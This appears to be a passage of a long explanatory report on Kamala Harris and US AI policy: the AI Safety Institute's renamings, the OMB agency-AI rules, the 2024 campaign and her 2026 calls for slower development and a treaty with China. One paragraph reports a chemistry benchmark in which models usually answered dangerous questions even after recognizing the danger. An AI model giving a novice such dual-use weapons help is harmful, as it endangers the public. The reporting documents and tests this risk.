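Of the initiatives Harris announced, the US AI Safety Institute lasted the longest, though it was later renamed. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. Harris said it would create rigorous standards for testing whether AI models were safe for public use. The White House assigned it to test models for dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and to write guidance that regulators could use on watermarks, discrimination and privacy. It could not stop a release or order a company to submit a model.

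The institute therefore depended on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024, giving it access to their new models before and after release. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested an updated Claude model and OpenAI's o1.

The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it toward national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI reached agreements with those three developers in 2026, and had renegotiated its OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Of the AI risks Harris described in London, the institute's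 new focus best matches the catastrophic ones, which she had argued were getting too much of the attention.

The center's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By the autumn the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

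Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News published in November, that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. The center could use the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why. That seems a more serious problem than the budget, because the center can't block a release and has little influence beyond what it tells people.

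Some of the center's work continues. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with the center. It consists of 600 chemistry questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and it is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice. The government had picked chemistry as the subject. Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the test. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that even when a model recognized that a question might be dangerous, it usually went on to answer.

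Harris announced the institute, but no statute created it, so a cabinet secretary was able to rename and redirect it easily. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the renamed center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The rules for federal agencies

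In London, Harris also announced a draft of the rules that the AI in Government Act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue. She had cosponsored the act as a senator. OMB received 208 comments on the draft in about a month, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), and issued the final version on 28 March 2024. O'Brien (2024) explained in *U.S. agencies must show their AI tools aren't harming people* that the rules dealt less with chatbots than with tools that agencies had used for years in decisions about immigration, housing and child welfare.

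On a call with reporters that day, Harris described three binding requirements (*Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Each agency had to verify that its AI did not endanger people's rights or safety, publish a yearly list of its AI systems with their risks and what it was doing about them, and appoint a chief AI officer. As an example, she said that if the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to use AI in its hospitals to help doctors diagnose patients, it would first have to show that the tool did not produce racially biased diagnoses.

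In the full text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB presumed that medical diagnosis affected both safety and rights, so the strictest duties applied. Before using the tool, the department would write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefit and possible failures, and the quality of the data behind it. Staff would test the tool in conditions close to those of a working hospital. Someone who had not helped develop the tool would then review the results.

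The department then had to check the program for bias. It had to look for gaps between racial groups, as there would be if the program found skin cancer reliably in white veterans but often missed it in Black veterans. It also had to look for cases where the program used some other fact about a patient as a stand-in for race. It had to reduce any gap that amounted to harmful bias, and stop using the program for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Once the program was running, the department had to train the doctors, keep monitoring the results and review them at least once a year. It had to notify veterans when the AI led to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a person or opt out.

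The second requirement would put the tool on the department's public list. The third made the chief AI officer responsible for all of this, and by July 2024 at least 57 agencies had appointed one. The job had an awkward conflict because the same official had to promote and police AI within the agency.

The officer could also exempt a tool if its output was not a main basis for the decision, for example because doctors relied mainly on other evidence. The officer could waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but had to tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Intelligence agencies did not have to apply the safeguards, and the rules did not cover national security systems. The rules also gave the public no new rights, so a misdiagnosed veteran could not sue under them. Harris's summary made the test sound a little stricter than it was,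 because the department would be judging its own tool.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office, to comply or stop using the AI. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but the OMB rules stayed in force until 3 April 2025, when OMB replaced them with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The two versions compare as follows for Harris's hospital example.

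| | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for diagnosis | Presumed to affect safety and rights | Presumed "high-impact" |
| Impact assessment, testing and independent review | Required | Required |
| Comparing accuracy across demographic groups | Required | No explicit requirement |
| Notifying a patient of an adverse decision | Required | Dropped |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilots |
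| Human review on appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Public list and chief AI officer | Required | Required |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) emphasized how much had survived, and it is right about the general structure. The new rules even added a requirement that a named official sign to accept the risk of each high-impact tool. But they dropped the requirement Harris had chosen as her example. An agency must still describe any data on protected groups and plan for unlawful discrimination where it expects some. It no longer has to check for a gap in accuracy between Black and white patients, which is easy to miss if nobody measures it. The right of appeal is also weaker, because a veteran who does not know that AI was involved has less reason to ask for a human review.

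The administration said it was removing obstacles to AI adoption. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk recast the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The new rules also exempt small, short pilots from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them, and let an official below that officer decide that a tool on the high-impact list does not belong there.

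The AI in Government Act partly explains the continuity, since the 2025 rules cite it as the law that required them. Trump's officials could loosen the guidance Harris had announced, but they could not simply abolish it while the act was in force.

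## The 2024 campaign and Harris's views on AI since

After a poor debate performance, many Democrats pressed Biden to step aside. He withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024 and endorsed Harris the same day. When Nover wrote *What Kamala Harris means for AI* two days later, Harris already had the support of most convention delegates, but it was still unclear which issues she would focus on. The delegates formally nominated her in an online vote that ended on 5 August, and she chose Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, as her running mate. She lost to Trump on 5 November, with 226 electoral votes to his 312 and 48.3 percent of the popular vote to his 49.8 percent.

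### What the campaign said about AI

AI was a minor subject in the race. Fortune reported that summer that people were discussing it widely but few voters ranked it among their top concerns. Harris mentioned AI once in her convention speech on 22 August, in a sentence promising that the United States would lead the world "on space and artificial intelligence" and that America, not China, would win "the competition for the 21st century". The party platform mentioned AI three times, according to GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?*, first in a promise to fund research and create jobs in the field.

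Harris raised AI again in her debate with Trump on 10 September. According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*, no candidate had mentioned AI in a general-election presidential debate before. Harris accused Trump of letting American chips go to China, where they helped modernize the army, and said the country should invest in its own technology to "win the race on AI and quantum computing". Trump answered that China had bought its chips from Taiwan.

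At a fundraiser in Manhattan on 22 September, Harris told donors that she would encourage AI and digital assets while protecting consumers and investors. Three days later, in an economic speech in Pittsburgh, she said the country should "remain dominant in AI". An 82-page economic plan published that day proposed tax credits for strategic industries, including AI. The campaign expected the credits to cost about $100 billion.

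Trump had promised to "cancel" Biden's executive order on AI. Context's *How do Trump and Harris differ on AI policy?* describes the choice as deregulation under Trump or stricter guidelines under Harris. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) argued that both wanted American dominance in technology but disagreed on how to achieve it. It also argued that security concerns, the industry's aims and competition with China would strongly influence either candidate.

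Harris promised little that was new on AI in her speeches, but the election mattered more to AI policy than they suggest. She gave no sign of wanting to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, so its reporting requirement would probably have survived under her. She may have promised so little partly because the election would affect AI policy even without new commitments from her.

### Fakes in the campaign

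Voters probably saw AI more in fake campaign material than in either candidate's policies. In late July 2024 Elon Musk reposted a video in which a cloned version of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Its maker had labeled it a parody, but Musk did not. In August Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at a Detroit airport was an AI fake. The crowd was real and numbered in the thousands. When Taylor Swift endorsed Harris after the September debate, she said AI images that falsely showed her supporting Trump had made her want to state her choice publicly.

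California's legislature was already considering bills against deceptive election deepfakes when Musk reposted the video. Governor Gavin Newsom cited it when he signed two of them into law that September. The video's maker, Christopher Kohls, sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws. He ruled that the law restricting what people could post violated the First Amendment, and that Section 230 barred the other, which required large platforms to block or label such material. Section 230 had also barred much of Harris's case against Backpage.

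### Protection or leadership?

In her 2023 London speech, Harris described people whom AI had harmed and accused some companies of putting profit ahead of the public, but in 2024 she mostly talked about beating China. She had also called the United States the world leader in AI in London, where she used this to argue that Washington could get other countries to agree on rules. During the campaign, she treated leadership as winning a race, which gives a country a reason to resist anything that slows it down.

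The setting explains some of this change. A candidate speaking to donors or an economic club has reasons to sound friendly to business, and Harris kept a clause about protecting consumers in her fundraising remarks. She also never retracted anything she had said in London. It seems more likely that she changed what she chose to talk about than what she believed.

Harris's last statement on AI in office supported an order on AI infrastructure that Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before Trump's inauguration. The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land where companies could build very large data centers. The companies would have to pay the full cost of building them and bring in enough clean power to match what they used. These conditions protected electricity customers and the climate, but the order's main purpose was to speed up construction so that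 the most advanced AI stayed in the United States. A vice president's support for the president's order is weak evidence of her personal priorities, but the statement fits what Harris had been saying since August. Trump replaced the order in July 2025 with one that dropped the clean-power conditions.

### Out of office

For the next year and a half Harris said little about AI policy. In March 2025 she spoke at HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas, but press coverage focused mostly on a story she told about ordering Doritos through a delivery app. That September she published *107 Days*, a day-by-day memoir of the campaign. AI had little part in the book or in her interviews about it, which were mainly about Biden's decision to run again and her own plans. She had decided in July not to run for governor of California, but in October she told the BBC, "I am not done," as quoted by Fox News.

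By the summer of 2026, Harris was a serious prospect for the 2028 presidential race. Thompson and VandeHei (2026), in *2028 Democratic power rankings, right now*, placed her first among likely Democratic nominees, citing her large lead among Black voters. They based the ranking on what party insiders were telling Axios, a news site, not on a poll. A month later, Axios asked possible candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders's push to pause AI development. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, reported that Harris did not respond.

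### The September warning

Three weeks later she called for AI development to slow down. On 8 September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, publicly warning that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) quotes a count of at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, who responded within about a day by calling for legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then issued his own warning. Trump dismissed such fears as a "hoax" and said he was the only guardrail AI needed.

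Harris responded in the middle of the month with a long online post urging slower AI development and calling on Trump to pursue an AI treaty with China, as Pinedo (2026) reported in *Kamala Harris viciously mocked with resurfaced bumbling 'two words' explanation of AI*. This went well beyond what she had asked for as vice president. Neither the voluntary commitments nor the executive order had included a call for slower development.

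However, other politicians had already taken similar positions by then. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, another possible candidate, had called for an AI treaty at a rally the weekend before. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, also wanted a slowdown, while his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to halt research on the most advanced models.

Conservative outlets responded to her post by recirculating the "two letters" clip from 2023. Arama (2026) set the post and the clip side by side in *Kamala's New AI Warning Meets Her Old 'It's Two Letters!' Explanation*, published on RedState. The clip may well hurt her credibility as a messenger, but it has no bearing on whether AI development should slow down. Several people who clearly understand the technology, including the heads of the companies building it, were asking for more government oversight that week.

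### Algorithms and yellow flowers

Harris gave her critics new material in an interview on 24 September, when the radio host Big Boy asked her how AI and social media were dividing the country and what that meant for the midterm elections. *Former AI Czar Kamala Harris Endeavors to Explain ‘Algorithm’ Using ‘Flowers’* (Austin, 2026) quotes her answer at length. She said people who keep seeing the same thing should "know that you are being targeted". Her example was someone who looks at a yellow flower and is then shown more yellow flowers, as though they could not be interested in a pink one. She recommended supporting independent journalism, understanding how the algorithm manipulates people, and finding ways to "psych it out a bit".

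Bolt (2026), in *Kamala Harris Tried to Explain How an Algorithm Works*, took the answer as a sign that Harris did not understand technology policy, but the example is reasonable. A recommendation system records what a user watches or lingers on, predicts which other posts would hold that user's attention, and shows those first. It uses each click to make the next prediction, so a passing interest can come to dominate what the user sees.

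Harris overstated two things. These systems usually mix in some unfamiliar material to find out what else a person likes, so a pink flower occasionally appears. She also said the companies were trying to "dumb people down", when their usual motive is to keep people watching so that they can sell advertising. Her answer was weaker on remedies. Advising people to get around an algorithm leaves the work to each user, and she proposed no rule for the platforms, although she had once sued companies over their handling of personal data.

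### Seoul

Her fullest public remarks on AI since leaving office came on 14 October 2026 at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul. She said governments and companies must act immediately on three "existential dangers": cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons, and systems escaping human control (Shim, 2026, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation*, Reuters). She said developers "have to be at the table" for there to be any safeguards, and added, "My concern is that the window is shutting."

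She also wanted the United States to work with China on international rules and standards for AI. She argued that the two countries' wider rivalry should not prevent this because there was "room for cooperation where our interests are aligned", and she called for "healthy and robust competition, but not conflict". She spent the rest of the appearance on trade and alliances. She criticized Trump's "erratic tariffs", praised South Korean investment in American shipbuilding and semiconductors, and said that growing cooperation among North Korea, Russia, China and Iran meant the allies had to strengthen deterrence.

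The list of dangers differs considerably from the one she gave in London, where she had extended the word "existential" to cover harms to individuals. In Seoul she used it for large-scale threats and included loss of human control, which she had left out in 2023. Of the three threats, loss of control comes closest to the usual meaning of an existential risk. A cyberattack could shut down a power grid and kill many people, but a country would normally recover from it. Reuters reports nothing from her about bias or deepfakes. This is weak evidence that she has dropped the full-spectrum argument, however, because an audience at a foreign policy institute would expect her to talk about security.

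There was some precedent for an agreement with Beijing. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither government wanted to give AI that control anyway. A treaty to slow development would require both to give up something they want, and each would need a way to check on the other. Nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could count missiles. Large data centers are probably the nearest equivalent in AI. They are hard to hide, but counting chips does not reveal what a model can do. An American president would also need two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. In Seoul Harris did not say what the rules should limit or how anyone would verify compliance.

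She was similarly vague about the developers. They know their systems better than any official does, so officials who write rules without them may get the technical details wrong. But a company that helps write the rules can also shape them to suit itself. Vice President JD Vance, a possible Republican candidate, made a similar complaint in September, saying AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". He was talking about the companies, not Harris, but the objection applies to her approach unless someone other than the developers makes the final decision.

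### Among the possible candidates for 2028

Other Democrats have made more detailed proposals. The table draws on Beeton's survey of 24 November, the Fox News and Reuters reports for Harris, and the Associated Press report *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026).

| Possible candidate | Position on AI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | Slower development, a treaty with China, developers involved in setting safeguards |
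| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Signed state laws on independent assessments of AI models; ordered faster work on a law providing for "kill switches" |
| Ro Khanna, representative from California | A federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation; criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model |
| Pete Buttigieg, former transportation secretary | Federal regulation similar to that of nuclear energy or aviation |
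| Jon Ossoff, senator from Georgia | Inspectors in the leading labs, new legislation and an AI treaty |
| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | Federal rules requiring independent outside oversight |
| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | A fund, paid for by AI companies, for workers the technology displaces |

Khanna's plan is the most specific, because it names an institution, a duty and a punishment. Newsom can point to laws already signed. Harris, like Buttigieg, holds no office and can only make proposals. She has more experience than most of the others in dealing with AI companies and foreign governments on this subject, so it is natural for her to emphasize a treaty, though a treaty depends more on another country's consent than anything else on the list.

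*Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes a study of nearly 30,000 posts on X from accounts linked to 21 possible Democratic candidates. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, and Harris was among those who commented more on AI. Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the study. The count also covered subjects such as data centers and phone bans in schools, so it is a rough guide to how much any candidate cares about AI safety.

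When asked in Seoul whether she would run in 2028, Harris said, "I'm still thinking about it. I haven't decided yet." On 1 December, *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) included her among eight leading potential candidates, five of them Democrats.
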